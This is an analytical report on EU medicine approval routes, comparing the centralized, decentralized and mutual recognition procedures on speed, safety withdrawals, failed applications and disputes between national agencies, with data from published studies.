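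Relying on foreign decisions makes a small agency quicker but doesn't solve this problem. When Swissmedic based its assessment on another agency's approval, its median time for new active substances fell to 307 days, but those applications had reached it 610 days after the EMA received them, because a company cannot use a foreign approval until it has one. Joint review, in which each agency still makes its own decision, works better. For the eight new drugs that Switzerland assessed in 2025 within the Access Consortium, a partnership with Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UK, the filing delay was 66 days and approval came 17 days after the EU's. Companies choose which drugs to put through joint review, so it might not work as well for every drug.

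### The United Kingdom before and after leaving

On 2 December 2020 the UK's regulator, the MHRA, authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for emergency supply. The FDA followed on 11 December and the EU on 21 December. The UK was still applying EU medicines law, which lets any member country temporarily allow an unauthorized product in an epidemic. The early authorization therefore did not require Brexit, although some British politicians credited it. Hungary used national emergency powers in early 2021 to allow Russian and Chinese vaccines, while most EU governments preferred to wait for a common decision.

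The EU granted a conditional marketing authorization, which covers the whole EU and obliges the company to supply further data, while the UK gave a temporary permission. The 19-day gap was therefore between different kinds of decision as well as different regulators. The UK was also not first for every vaccine. It approved AstraZeneca's on 30 December, a month before the EU, but the EU approved Moderna's two days before the UK and Johnson & Johnson's more than two months before.

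Britain's early start also gave EU assessors safety information before they approved the vaccine. On the first day of vaccination, two health workers had severe allergic reactions, and the MHRA issued a warning the next day, almost two weeks before the EU approval.

Until the UK left the EMA system at the end of 2020, a centrally approved drug became legal there on the same day as in the EU. Since then, a British approval has required a separate application. For three years the MHRA could rely on European Commission decisions, and in January 2024 it opened a broader recognition route. A company with an approval from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore can now ask the MHRA to build on that agency's assessment. The MHRA aims to decide recent, straightforward cases within 60 days and others within 110.

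British patients have mostly waited longer than before. A 2024 analysis by the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, found that of the drugs the EU approved in the year to December 2023, the UK had approved four sooner than the EU and 56 later, and had not approved another eight by March 2024. Between 2021 and 2025 the UK approved 188 new active substances, nearly a fifth fewer than the EMA's 231, according to EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, whose count excludes Covid-19 products. The UK total was slightly above those of Japan (183), Switzerland (178) and Canada (171).

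The comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving the EU system, because the MHRA also lost staff and built up a backlog in these years, and drug companies have complained about British prices. The figures are also too early to show the full effect of the 2024 route. But the pattern resembles Switzerland's. The UK can review quickly, and its 60-day target is far shorter than anything the EU offers, but the 60 days start only after another regulator has finished its review and the company has decided that Britain is worth another application.

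### Approval does not mean patients can get the drug

After a centralized approval, patients still wait for the company to launch the drug in their country and for national decisions on price and reimbursement. In a 2025 edition of EFPIA's availability survey, the average time from approval to reimbursement ranged from about 130 days in Germany to more than 800 in Portugal. German public insurance generally covers a new drug from its launch, while price negotiations continue, whereas many other countries negotiate the price before covering a drug.

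A study commissioned by EFPIA looked at new drugs an average of 25 months after approval. Where companies had applied for reimbursement, 55% of applications had succeeded, 37% were still pending, and the rest had been refused or withdrawn. The industry has an interest in showing that governments cause the delays, and a company may postpone launch in a low-price country to keep that price from affecting negotiations elsewhere. Whoever is responsible, the delays in Germany and Portugal differ by more than 600 days, while the new EU law takes 30 days off the committee's limit.

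### Deadlines and safety

Quickly reviewed drugs might be less safe because assessors had too little time, or because the agency accepted thin evidence to speed up a drug for a fatal disease. They might also be safer, since an application with clear results and few problems takes less time to check. A simple comparison of fast and slow approvals cannot separate these effects, so the most useful studies use cases where something other than the drug determined how long the review took.

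A 1992 American law let the FDA collect fees from companies in return for deadlines on its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

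These estimates were fragile. The FDA withdraws few drugs, so the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals was wide (1.3 to 27.8), and reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result. FDA staff also found errors in the data, and the corrected estimates were weaker. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before deadlines to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that one reason was that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

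*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) studied a later group, the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. After adjustment for other characteristics of the drugs, events were 1.9 times as frequent among near-deadline approvals as among others, but 0.46 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days.

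If haste were the problem, the drugs with the shortest reviews should have had the worst safety records. The two results are consistent if the risk comes from reaching a deadline with doubts unresolved, and very short reviews mostly happen when a drug is easy to assess. A less worrying explanation for the deadline effect is that reviewers may settle clear cases early and be left with difficult ones near the deadline. Those drugs would have had more problems however long the FDA took. Neither study can fully separate these explanations, since the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve late. Safety events are also recorded only when a regulator notices a problem, so drugs that doctors and regulators watch more closely will tend to have more of them.

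The quality of the evidence behind an approval seems to matter more than the length of the review. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on an early indicator such as tumor shrinkage before a trial has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) found that the FDA later changed boxed warnings and contraindications at a 48% higher rate for drugs that had gone through any of its expedited development or review programs than for other drugs. Some added risk is expected when seriously ill patients get a drug sooner, and many of them would accept it.

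All of these studies concern American approvals, whereas in Europe the EMA's committee can stop the clock while it waits for a company's answers, so it has less reason to approve a drug with open questions just to meet a deadline. Companies that cannot answer often withdraw. In 2025 they withdrew 20 applications before the committee reached an opinion, mostly because the data were insufficient, while the committee issued only seven negative opinions. The new 180-day limit still allows these pauses, so the American evidence suggests it should add little risk. Tighter limits on clock stops could get drugs to patients sooner without reducing safety if they only make companies prepare better applications. But if they push the committee to decide on incomplete answers, they could recreate in Europe the pressure that Carpenter and colleagues described.

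## Do centrally approved drugs have fewer safety failures?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether centrally approved drugs prove dangerous less often than similar drugs assessed by a single country. Researchers' counts of safety withdrawals, centralized approvals and failed applications show no clear advantage for either route, but the numbers are too small, and the drugs too different, to rule out a moderate advantage.

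### Nineteen withdrawals in ten years

The best list of failures comes from McNaughton, Huet and Shakir (2014), *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*. They searched the websites of the World Health Organization, the EMA and the national agencies for drugs that regulators or companies withdrew for safety reasons between 2002 and 2011, and found 19 that were withdrawn in every EU country. The study does not compare approval routes, but one of its tables lists four of the 19 as centrally authorized: valdecoxib, rosiglitazone, rimonabant and sitaxentan.

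Four out of 19 is weak evidence that the centralized procedure is safer, because 11 of the other 15 drugs came onto the market before it began in 1995. Five of them, including the antipsychotic thioridazine and the opioid painkiller dextropropoxyphene, were on sale even before the 1965 directive. Their withdrawal decades later reveals little about how well national agencies assess drugs today.

That leaves eight drugs launched after 1995, when both kinds of route were open. The table below, compiled from the study's data, shows that they divide evenly between the two.

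| Drug | Use | On the market | Main safety concern | Centrally authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Pain and inflammation | 1999–2004 | Blood clots | No |
| Sibutramine | Obesity | 1999–2010 | Heart and circulation | No |
| Rosiglitazone | Diabetes | 2000–2010 | Heart and circulation | Yes |
| Valdecoxib | Pain and inflammation | 2003–2005 | Heart, circulation and skin | Yes |
| Ximelagatran | Preventing blood clots | 2003–2006 | Liver damage | No |
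| Lumiracoxib | Pain and inflammation | 2003–2007 | Liver damage | No |
| Rimonabant | Obesity | 2006–2008 | Psychiatric disorders | Yes |
| Sitaxentan | High blood pressure in the lungs | 2006–2010 | Liver damage | Yes |

The result is the same for the quickest failures. Six of the 19 drugs left the market within five years of launch, and three of those six were centrally authorized. Rofecoxib, valdecoxib and lumiracoxib offer the closest comparison because all three are COX-2 inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers. All three failed, including the one that was centrally authorized.

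The list excludes vaccines and biological drugs, which favors the centralized procedure, since most failures among biotechnology medicines would count against it.

### Withdrawals as a share of approvals

A fair comparison also needs the number of drugs each route approved. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) identified 185 novel medicines, including biological drugs, approved through the centralized procedure between 2001 and 2010. The study searched the websites of the French, Dutch, Spanish and British agencies and found that five of these medicines had been withdrawn by April 2013, a rate of 2.7%. With so few withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 6.2%.

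Only two of the five, rimonabant and sitaxentan, are among the 19 drugs above. Two others, efalizumab and drotrecogin alfa, are biological drugs, and the fifth, laropiprant, left the market in 2013. Zeitoun and colleagues do not report the withdrawal of valdecoxib, although it was launched and withdrawn within their study period. Including it would raise the rate to 3.2%.

No such rate exists for new drugs that used the other routes, because nobody has published the number approved. The nearest figure comes from *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015), which reports that 600 of the 10,392 mutual recognition and decentralized procedures completed between 2006 and 2013 involved a full dossier. A full dossier is the complete set of laboratory and clinical data that a new drug needs. The 600 procedures do not equal 600 new drugs, because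 one drug can go through more than one procedure and a full dossier can concern a substance already on sale.

Without the missing number, the even split among the eight newer drugs is hard to interpret. If the centralized procedure approved two thirds of all new drugs in those years, its failure rate was half that of the other routes. If it approved one third, its rate was double. Chance also adds uncertainty. Even if each route had approved the same number of drugs, a four-to-four split would be compatible with a centralized failure rate anywhere from about one fifth to more than five times that of the other routes.

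An older British study offers a rough substitute. It found that 22 of 583 new active substances (3.8%, 95% confidence interval 2.4% to 5.7%) left the UK market for safety reasons between 1972 and 1994, according to *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions* (Lane, Lynn and Shakir, 2018). That interval overlaps heavily with the one for centrally approved drugs, whose rate could plausibly be anywhere from about four percentage points lower than the British rate to two points higher.

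The British drugs also had more time to fail. Some had been on the market for more than 20 years, compared with two to 12 years for the centrally approved drugs. This probably matters less than it seems, because half of the British withdrawals came within four years of launch. The larger problem is that the British drugs date from an earlier era, with weaker trials and monitoring, so a lower failure rate for the newer drugs would not show that centralization caused the improvement.

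Lane and colleagues also extended the list of withdrawals, but this did little to clarify the comparison. They found 18 medicines that regulators or companies removed or suspended for safety reasons in at least one EU country between July 2012 and the end of 2016. Thirteen were first authorized in Europe before 1995. Only laropiprant, sold in combination with nicotinic acid to treat abnormal blood fats, also appears among the centrally approved drugs that Zeitoun and colleagues studied.

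### Failed applications

A stricter procedure should turn away more applications, so application failure rates are another way to compare procedures. Researchers count refused and withdrawn applications together because companies often withdraw an application once they expect a refusal.

*Licensing failure in the European decentralised procedure* (Langedijk, Ebbers and colleagues, 2016) examined 492 decentralized procedures submitted between 2008 and 2012 with the Netherlands as reference member state. Of these, 48 (9.8%) failed, with agencies refusing eight and companies withdrawing 40. An earlier study it cites found that 27.1% of centralized applications failed.

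| Applications | Number | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch-led decentralized, all | 492 | 9.8% |
| Of which generics | 396 | 8.6% |
| Of which hybrids | 48 | 18.8% |
| Of which full dossiers | 12 | 8.3% |
| Centralized, earlier study | not given | 27.1% |

The centralized procedure had nearly three times the failure rate of the Dutch-led procedures, but the type of product seems to explain much of the gap. About 80% of the Dutch-led procedures were for generics, which need no new proof that the substance works. Hybrids, which differ from the original in ways such as dose, form or intended use, often need further studies, and they failed about twice as often as generics. Langedijk and colleagues also cite a failure rate of 26.5% for new drugs in the United States, almost the same as the centralized rate in Europe, which suggests that about a quarter of new drugs failed in both systems.

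The Dutch sample allows almost no direct comparison for new drugs because it contains only 12 procedures with a full dossier, one of which failed. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.2% to 38%, which includes the centralized rate.

Generics allow a better comparison, because many of them also use the centralized procedure. According to EMA's *Monthly figures* for December 2010, generics made up 51 of the 125 centralized applications finalized in 2009, and about 80 in the four years from 2007. Hitsch and Seifert (2026), in *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures*, found that companies withdrew 27 generic applications from the centralized procedure between 2006 and 2024. If the EMA had finalized generics at the 2007–2010 pace throughout that period, withdrawals would be about 7% of the total, close to the 8.6% in the Dutch sample.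 This estimate assumes a constant pace, relies on an unusually busy 2009, and leaves out refusals, but it gives no reason to think that the centralized procedure is much stricter with the same kind of product.

However, Ebbers and colleagues surveyed research-based drug companies and makers of non-prescription medicines, and estimated that 11% of these companies' mutual recognition and decentralized procedures failed before any formal dispute between countries. The European generics association had declined to take part, so generics alone may not explain the low rate. But only 16 of 58 companies replied, with data on 208 procedures, and many of their products probably contained well-known substances, as generics do.

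More recent data suggest that centralized applications still fail more often than the Dutch-led ones did, although less often than in the earlier study. In 2025, the EMA recommended 104 medicines and issued seven negative opinions, and companies withdrew 20 applications, for a failure rate of about 21%. Hitsch and Seifert counted 244 withdrawn applications for a first authorization between 2006 and 2024. The EU approved 1,215 medicines in those years that were still authorized in 2026, suggesting a failure rate of about 17%. Omitting refusals lowers this estimate, while omitting approvals that have since lapsed raises it.

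A failed application does not necessarily mean that a regulator kept a dangerous drug off the market. In the Dutch sample, only four of the 93 major objections in failed procedures concerned safety. Most of the rest concerned manufacturing quality or whether a copy was equivalent to the original. In seven cases, the company withdrew even though no major objection remained.

Centralized applications fail for different reasons, but safety is not the main one for them either. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers 47 full-dossier applications that failed between 2021 and 2025, 16 through a negative opinion and 31 through withdrawal. The committee criticized the design of the trials in 36 cases, found too little evidence that the drug worked in 33, and raised major safety concerns in 20. Many applications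 had several of these problems. The study includes only failed applications, so it provides no failure rate. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers work for a consultancy that specializes in drug regulation.

A high failure rate can reflect weak applications as easily as strict reviewers. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the decentralized rate is low partly because agencies and companies discuss problems during the procedure, giving companies time to fix them. They add that the decentralized assessment is as rigorous as the centralized assessment of new substances. That may be true, but the data do not test the claim, and three of the paper's five authors worked for the Dutch agency whose procedures they studied.

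### How the mix of drugs distorts the comparison

Comparing the routes partly means comparing different types of drug. Generics accounted for 78% of the mutual recognition and decentralized procedures that Ebbers and colleagues counted, and they are safer than new drugs for a reason unrelated to the agency that assesses them. Doctors have usually prescribed the original for years before a company may copy it, so drugs with serious hidden dangers have often already left the market.

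Dividing withdrawn substances by approval procedures gives a misleadingly low withdrawal rate for drugs without central authorization, because most of the procedures were for copies of substances with a long record of use. The 10,392 procedures took place over eight years, which implies about 13,000 in ten. Dividing the 15 withdrawn drugs without central authorization by 13,000 gives a rate of about 0.1%, less than a twentieth of the 2.7% for novel centrally approved medicines.

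Old drugs distort the comparison in the opposite direction. A national authorization might date from the 1950s, while the oldest centralized one dates from 1995. Old drugs entered the market with less evidence, and their risks have had longer to emerge. Rawson (2016), discussing reviews of past withdrawals, argues that drugs introduced before governments tightened their rules after thalidomide have little relevance to current safety. Excluding those drugs from the 19 withdrawals would remove several national drugs and no centrally authorized ones.

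Withdrawal rates also depend on which diseases the drugs treat. Cancer drugs with new active substances must use the centralized procedure, and patients and doctors accept severe side effects from them that would get a cough medicine withdrawn. None of the 19 withdrawn drugs treated cancer. The centralized procedure may therefore have a low withdrawal rate partly because it handles many drugs that regulators would keep on the market despite serious harm. But these drugs are also newer and their effects less certain, which should raise the rate.

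Even among new drugs outside the compulsory groups, companies chose the approval route. A company unsure of its drug might have preferred a familiar national agency, or it might have wanted the larger market that a single application opens. Nobody has established which motive was more common, so it is unclear whether the drugs sent to the EMA were safer or riskier to begin with.

### What a withdrawal measures

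A drug is withdrawn for safety reasons when an agency has approved it, its risks turn out to exceed its benefits, and someone discovers the problem and acts on it. The withdrawal rate is therefore the share of approved drugs that are unsafe, multiplied by the share of those that regulators or companies remove.

Suppose 4% of the drugs approved through one route are unsafe and monitoring exposes half of them within ten years, while 2% of those approved through another route are unsafe and monitoring exposes all of them in that time. Both routes then have a withdrawal rate of 2%, but half of the first route's unsafe drugs are still on the market. A route might have no withdrawals because its assessors are excellent or because nobody monitors patients after approval.

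The two withdrawn obesity drugs show why time on the market is hard to interpret. Rimonabant, which was centrally authorized, was withdrawn after two years, while sibutramine, which was not, stayed on the market for 11. The dates alone don't show whether the EU made the worse mistake with rimonabant, because its problems emerged almost at once, or whether regulators corrected that mistake faster. The drugs were also launched seven years apart.

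The committee may have weighed the evidence reasonably when it approved rimonabant and sitaxentan, and been unlucky. McNaughton and colleagues note that regulators already knew about rimonabant's psychiatric side effects and sitaxentan's effects on the liver, and judged that the benefits were greater. Later data showed that patients taking rimonabant had twice the risk of psychiatric side effects of those on placebo. Sitaxentan's maker withdrew the drug after two patients died of liver injury.

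When harms are discovered slowly, an approval route can also look safe for decades. Benfluorex, which doctors prescribed for diabetes-related and weight problems, was on sale from 1974 until 2009, when regulators acted on evidence that it damaged heart valves. A study of withdrawals that ended in 2008 would have counted it as a success. By 2012 the European database of suspected side effects held 3,439 reports of heart valve disorders linked to the drug.

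Withdrawal counts also depend on how withdrawals are defined. The 19 withdrawals include removals by companies as well as by regulators, and a company may drop a drug for commercial reasons that it prefers not to emphasize. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found that companies had discontinued 88 of the 166 drugs removed from the US market since 1955 and that the FDA had withdrawn the other 78. In Europe, Lane and colleagues counted eight suspensions, six withdrawals and four revocations, and suggest that regulators may now suspend some drugs that they would once have withdrawn. A drop in withdrawals could therefore reflect a change in terms rather than in safety.

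Counting only EU-wide withdrawals also leaves out a kind of failure that occurs almost entirely among nationally approved drugs. McNaughton and colleagues found another 12 drugs that left the market in some EU countries but not in others. Nimesulide, an anti-inflammatory painkiller linked to liver damage, left the market in Spain, Finland, Belgium and Ireland but remained on sale in 15 member countries, and in 2010 the EMA judged that its benefits outweighed its risks. If all 12 were nationally approved and counted as failures, the centralized procedure would account for four of 31 withdrawals instead of four of 19. But if the EMA was right about nimesulide, those four countries were wrong to remove it.

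Safety warnings are more common than withdrawals, but agencies differ in how many they record. Zeitoun and colleagues studied four agencies and found that at least one had issued a safety letter to doctors, or reported a withdrawal, for 53 of the 185 centrally approved medicines (29%). The French agency had done so for 50 medicines, the British for 45, the Dutch for 44 and the Spanish for only 21, although all four were responsible for the same list of drugs. The Spanish agency may have published fewer letters, or some of the drugs may not have been on sale in Spain. A difference in warnings between approval routes could therefore come from how agencies communicate rather than from how safe the drugs are.

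*Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites earlier work that found regulators were more likely to update the official product information of nationally authorized drugs than that of EU-authorized ones. This could mean that nationally authorized drugs have more undiscovered risks at approval, or equally that many are old and their product information needed more correction.

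### A study that could isolate the route

The best opportunity to test this comes from changes in the law that forced some drugs into the centralized procedure for reasons unrelated to their individual safety. In November 2005 the EU extended the requirement to orphan medicines and new active substances for cancer, HIV/AIDS, diabetes and neurodegenerative diseases. In May 2008 it added new active substances for autoimmune and viral diseases. New drugs for many other conditions, including high blood pressure and depression, could still use either the centralized procedure or another route.

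A researcher could compare the safety records of new diabetes drugs approved before and after the 2005 change, and do the same for new blood pressure drugs. If all new drugs became safer over those years, both groups should have improved. Any additional improvement among the diabetes drugs could be an effect of the centralized procedure. The 2008 change would allow the same test with different diseases, which would help show whether the first result was a coincidence.

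The study should follow each drug for the same period, such as ten years after approval, so that older drugs don't have more time to fail. It should count substances instead of procedures, exclude generics, and record new contraindications and serious warnings as well as withdrawals. It should use the same source of records for every approval route. Since 2012, when the single EU safety committee began work, differences between the routes have been less likely to come from monitoring.

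One serious obstacle for the study is that many companies used the centralized procedure before they had to. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, was centrally authorized and on the market by 2000, five years before the procedure became compulsory for diabetes drugs. If most diabetes drugs had already taken that route, the 2005 law changed little, and the study would compare two nearly identical groups.

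The other obstacle is the small number of new drugs. A simple comparison needs about 750 drugs per route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between withdrawal rates of 3% and 6%. The centralized procedure approved 185 novel medicines in a decade, so it would take about 40 years to approve that many. Serious warnings are more practical to study because they are more frequent. Detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% would take about 290 drugs per route, although the before-and-after design would need more because it compares four groups instead of two.

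No study of this kind appears to exist. The new EU law will limit how long researchers can collect data for one, because the national routes will receive almost no new drugs from December 2028.

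## What happens when one country's approval must be accepted by others?

Outside the centralized procedure, one national agency assesses a drug, and the other countries where the company has applied normally have to accept the result. How well this protects patients depends partly on how closely those countries check the first agency's work and what they can do if they disagree. In 2019 they formally disputed fewer than 1% of applications. Between 2006 and 2013, about four in five disputed drugs were still approved.

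### The only ground for refusing

Suppose Denmark has assessed the blood pressure tablet from the earlier example and Portugal wants to refuse it. The only ground allowed is a "potential serious risk to public health". A 2006 European Commission guideline defines this as a significant probability that the drug, used as proposed, will cause a serious hazard. A hazard is serious if it could kill or endanger a patient, put them in hospital or keep them there longer, or cause lasting disability or a birth defect. Portugal must justify its objection in detail, according to *Mutual Recognition and the Ever-incomplete Internal Market for Pharmaceuticals* (Röttger-Wirtz, 2020), a legal study of the recognition routes.

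The EU's Court of Justice has enforced this limit. In the *Synthon* case, the Danish agency had approved a copy of another company's drug, but the British agency refused to recognize the approval because it did not accept that the two products were similar enough. The court ruled in 2008 that the procedure would be meaningless if a country could reassess all or part of an application. It also held that such a refusal was a serious enough breach of EU law to make a government liable for damages. In a 2013 case about a veterinary drug, a German federal court similarly held that an agency has neither the duty nor the right to review the first agency's assessment unless there is a serious risk to health.

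Under these rulings, an agency such as Portugal's has to study the file closely to find a serious risk that Denmark missed, but it is not legally allowed to repeat the assessment.

Portugal has more say in the decentralized procedure than under mutual recognition. Advocate General Bobek, who advised the court in a later case, compared the decentralized procedure to cooking with friends, and mutual recognition to sharing a meal that someone has already prepared. But even in the decentralized procedure, once all the countries involved have agreed, none of them can reopen the question.

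### From an objection to a binding decision

If Portugal and Denmark cannot settle their disagreement during the normal procedure, it goes to a coordination group of the national agencies. *CMDh report to PCWP/HCPWP*, a presentation by two of the group's members (Malvik and Vokrouhlická, 2025), explains that each EU country appoints one member, as do Norway and Iceland, and that the group meets every month except August. Members represent their own agency's position, whereas the EMA's committee gives a joint scientific opinion.

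The group has 60 days to reach a consensus, and the company can present its case in writing or in person. If the members agree, each country issues or refuses its authorization accordingly. If any country still disagrees, the case goes to the EMA's main committee. It then follows the same steps as a centralized application, ending in a Commission decision that binds every country involved.

A single objection can therefore move the decision from one country to a European committee. A decision in the company's favor requires Portugal to approve the tablet. A decision against it keeps the tablet out of all four countries, and under mutual recognition, Feick notes, the company also risks its original Danish authorization.

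Few disputes reach the committee. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) list only one, over Melatomed, a product containing the sleep hormone melatonin. The committee took it up on 16 October 2025 and finished eight weeks later.

### Why the earlier recognition schemes failed

Under the 1975 scheme, a company with an approval in one country could ask at least five others to follow it. A committee of national representatives discussed any objections, but no country had to accept its advice. Companies used the scheme only four times in its first four years, and at least one country objected each time. In eight years, companies submitted 41 applications. The 1983 revision lowered the minimum to two countries, but countries still objected to every application.

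The mutual recognition procedure of 1995 added binding arbitration, but companies could avoid it by withdrawing their application from the objecting country and keeping their approvals everywhere else. This was usually better than going to arbitration, which delayed sales in larger markets and risked losing them all. According to Feick, national agencies completed 1,399 mutual recognition procedures between 1995 and 2001, and only ten disputes went to arbitration.

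Withdrawals show that countries disagreed more often than those figures suggest. Companies withdrew from at least one country in 47% of the procedures completed in 1998 and in 30.5% of those completed in 2000. In a study of procedures from 2000, new substances accounted for only about 10% of withdrawals, while generics accounted for almost half.

France accounted for almost half of the withdrawals in that study. The French agency insisted that a generic's official product information match the original's, partly because French pharmacists could replace a prescribed brand with a generic. That replacement is difficult if the two leaflets list different uses or side effects. Many of these objections therefore concerned how the French health system worked rather than whether the drug was dangerous.

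In a survey that Feick cites, 12 of 15 agencies were satisfied with mutual recognition, compared with 23 of 52 companies. Feick attributes the difference to the autonomy that agencies kept under the procedure. The 2004 reform stopped companies from avoiding arbitration by withdrawing their applications in the objecting country, although they can still withdraw before a formal dispute begins.

### How often countries object

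Ebbers and colleagues give the fullest account of disputes since that reform. They counted 10,392 procedures between 2006 and 2013, and in 377 of them a dispute was referred to the coordination group.

| | Mutual recognition | Decentralized | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures completed | 2,822 | 7,570 | 10,392 |
| Referred | 242 (8.6%) | 135 (1.8%) | 377 (3.6%) |
| Referred and not approved | 41 | 29 | 70 |
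| Not approved after referral, as a share of all procedures | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The coordination group settled 272 of the 377 disputes itself, with 239 approvals and 33 failures. The other 105 went to the EMA's committee, where 68 drugs won approval and 37 did not. Objecting countries blocked 70 applications, or 19% of those they disputed. Their influence may have been greater, because some drugs won approval only for fewer uses or fewer patients, and the study did not count these restrictions.

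Referral was almost five times as common under mutual recognition as under the decentralized procedure. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that countries are more willing to revise a draft than to change the terms of an authorization they have already granted. Companies may also find it easier to withdraw from a decentralized procedure, since they have no existing approval to protect, and then apply again with different claims or in different countries. Some of the gap may therefore reflect disagreements in the decentralized procedure that ended before anyone recorded them.

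Although the law allows objections only for serious risks to health, few referrals were about known dangers. Safety was the only type of concern in 19 cases, and all 19 drugs were approved. Another 30 referrals concerned the wording of the product information, and only one of those applications failed. Countries had more success when they questioned the design of a clinical study or whether a generic was equivalent to the original. Of the 128 applications referred on these grounds, 42 failed.

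Countries referred 10.5% of applications for new drugs (those with a full dossier) and 3.1% of those for generics. Once referred, applications for new drugs were less likely to fail. Of 63 such applications, 4 failed, compared with 50 of 248 for generics.

### Better agreement or weaker scrutiny

The share of procedures that led to a referral fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Röttger-Wirtz reports that it fell further, to 0.9% in 2016 and 0.8% in 2019. The number of disputes reaching the EMA's committee has also dropped, from an average of 13 a year between 2006 and 2013 to one in 2025.

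Companies' growing use of the decentralized procedure explains only a small part of the decline in the referral rate. Mutual recognition fell from 53% of completed procedures in 2007 to 25% in 2019. If each route's referral rate had stayed at its 2006–2013 average, this shift would have lowered the overall rate from 5.4% to 3.5%. The actual rate fell from about 11% to 0.8%.

Röttger-Wirtz concludes that trust between agencies has improved significantly. Ebbers and colleagues also emphasize learning. The 2006 guideline clarified what counts as a serious risk, agencies got better at settling differences early, and companies learned from earlier disputes how to prepare their applications. The countries have also been aligning the product information of older drugs, which removes a common cause of disagreement.

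But agencies may also be checking each other's assessments less closely than before. An objection takes staff time and usually fails, and since *Synthon* it can also expose a government to a claim for damages. An agency that leads many assessments may hesitate to challenge colleagues who will later judge its own work. The workload alone makes close checking difficult. In 2019 Germany's main drug agency took part in 943 decentralized procedures and led 286 of them. Other agencies led the remaining 657, or about 13 a week. By comparison, EMA received 105 applications for the centralized procedure in all of 2025.

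Companies may also be avoiding disputes, as they did before 2004. In the survey by Ebbers and colleagues, companies withdrew their application in at least one country in 34 of 208 procedures (16%), while only ten procedures led to a referral. Most of these withdrawals were for reasons other than safety. The coordination group's website does not report applications that companies withdraw early, so an increase in such withdrawals would look like an increase in agreement.

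The number of applications that failed after referral fell from 53 in 4,245 procedures in 2006–2009 (about 12 per 1,000) to 17 in 6,140 in 2010–2013 (about 3 per 1,000). This is rough evidence that serious disputes became rarer too. If agencies had only learned to drop trivial objections, referrals would have fallen but the number of these failures would have stayed about the same. Either fewer weak applications got as far as a dispute, or agencies were missing more of them.

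Better records could show whether referrals fell because agencies resolved problems earlier or because they scrutinized applications less. The agencies could publish how many questions other countries raise during each assessment. If the questions stayed as numerous and searching while referrals fell, the agencies were probably resolving problems earlier. If the number of questions also fell, weaker scrutiny would be more plausible, although better applications could have the same effect. A more direct test would be to give a random sample of approved applications to an agency that had no part in the original procedure and count the serious problems it found. Researchers could also check whether drugs approved after 2010 needed more safety restrictions or manufacturing corrections than similar drugs approved before.

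### Disputes by lead country

The outcome of a dispute varied greatly with the reference member state.

| Lead country | Referrals | Not approved | Share not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 54 | 29 | 54% |
| Germany | 68 | 9 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 86 | 22 | 26% |

Chance is unlikely to explain why no Swedish-led referrals failed, since about seven would have failed at the overall rate of 19%. These figures are not enough to conclude that the Danish agency approved drugs too easily.

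These figures cover only disputed applications, and Ebbers and colleagues had no data on how many procedures each country led in those years. Denmark's 29 failures would be about 2% of its work if it had led 1,500 procedures, but almost 6% if it had led 500. An agency could have a high failure rate among its referrals because other countries disputed its work rarely, and only when they had a strong case.

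The mix of drugs also varied between lead countries, and about 26% of referred applications for heart and circulation drugs failed, compared with about 3% for cancer and immune system drugs. Failures may also be connected. Generic makers sometimes sell the same product under several names, so one flawed study could cause several applications to fail. The paper's analysis could not adjust for any of this.

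A failed application also does not prove that the lead agency was wrong. The company may have withdrawn it, or the other countries may have been too strict. In *Synthon*, the British refusal to recognize a Danish approval broke the law. Sweden's perfect record could likewise reflect either careful Swedish assessments or weak objections from other countries.

### Whether companies choose lenient lead countries

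Companies choose a few agencies to lead most assessments. When Ebbers and colleagues checked the agencies' shared product index, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK had led the assessments for 69% of the authorizations in it. Denmark and Sweden are small markets, so companies must choose them for some reason other than the number of patients.

Legal scholars cited by Röttger-Wirtz worry that agencies compete for assessment work on speed, fees and even strictness, which could lead to a race to the bottom. In the European Commission's 2020 study, industry representatives said they choose between routes based on speed, target markets and the cost of getting and keeping an approval, but companies would be unlikely to admit to seeking a lenient assessor.

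Companies are more open about choosing the other countries in a procedure on the basis of those countries' rules. The Commission's study gives the example of the painkiller ibuprofen, which one country might allow for back pain and another only for migraine. In the centralized procedure, a generic maker would probably have to accept the most conservative country's view. In the national routes, it can apply in countries where the permitted uses are more attractive. This does less harm to the strict country's patients than a lenient lead assessment could, because a country's rules on use apply only in its own market.

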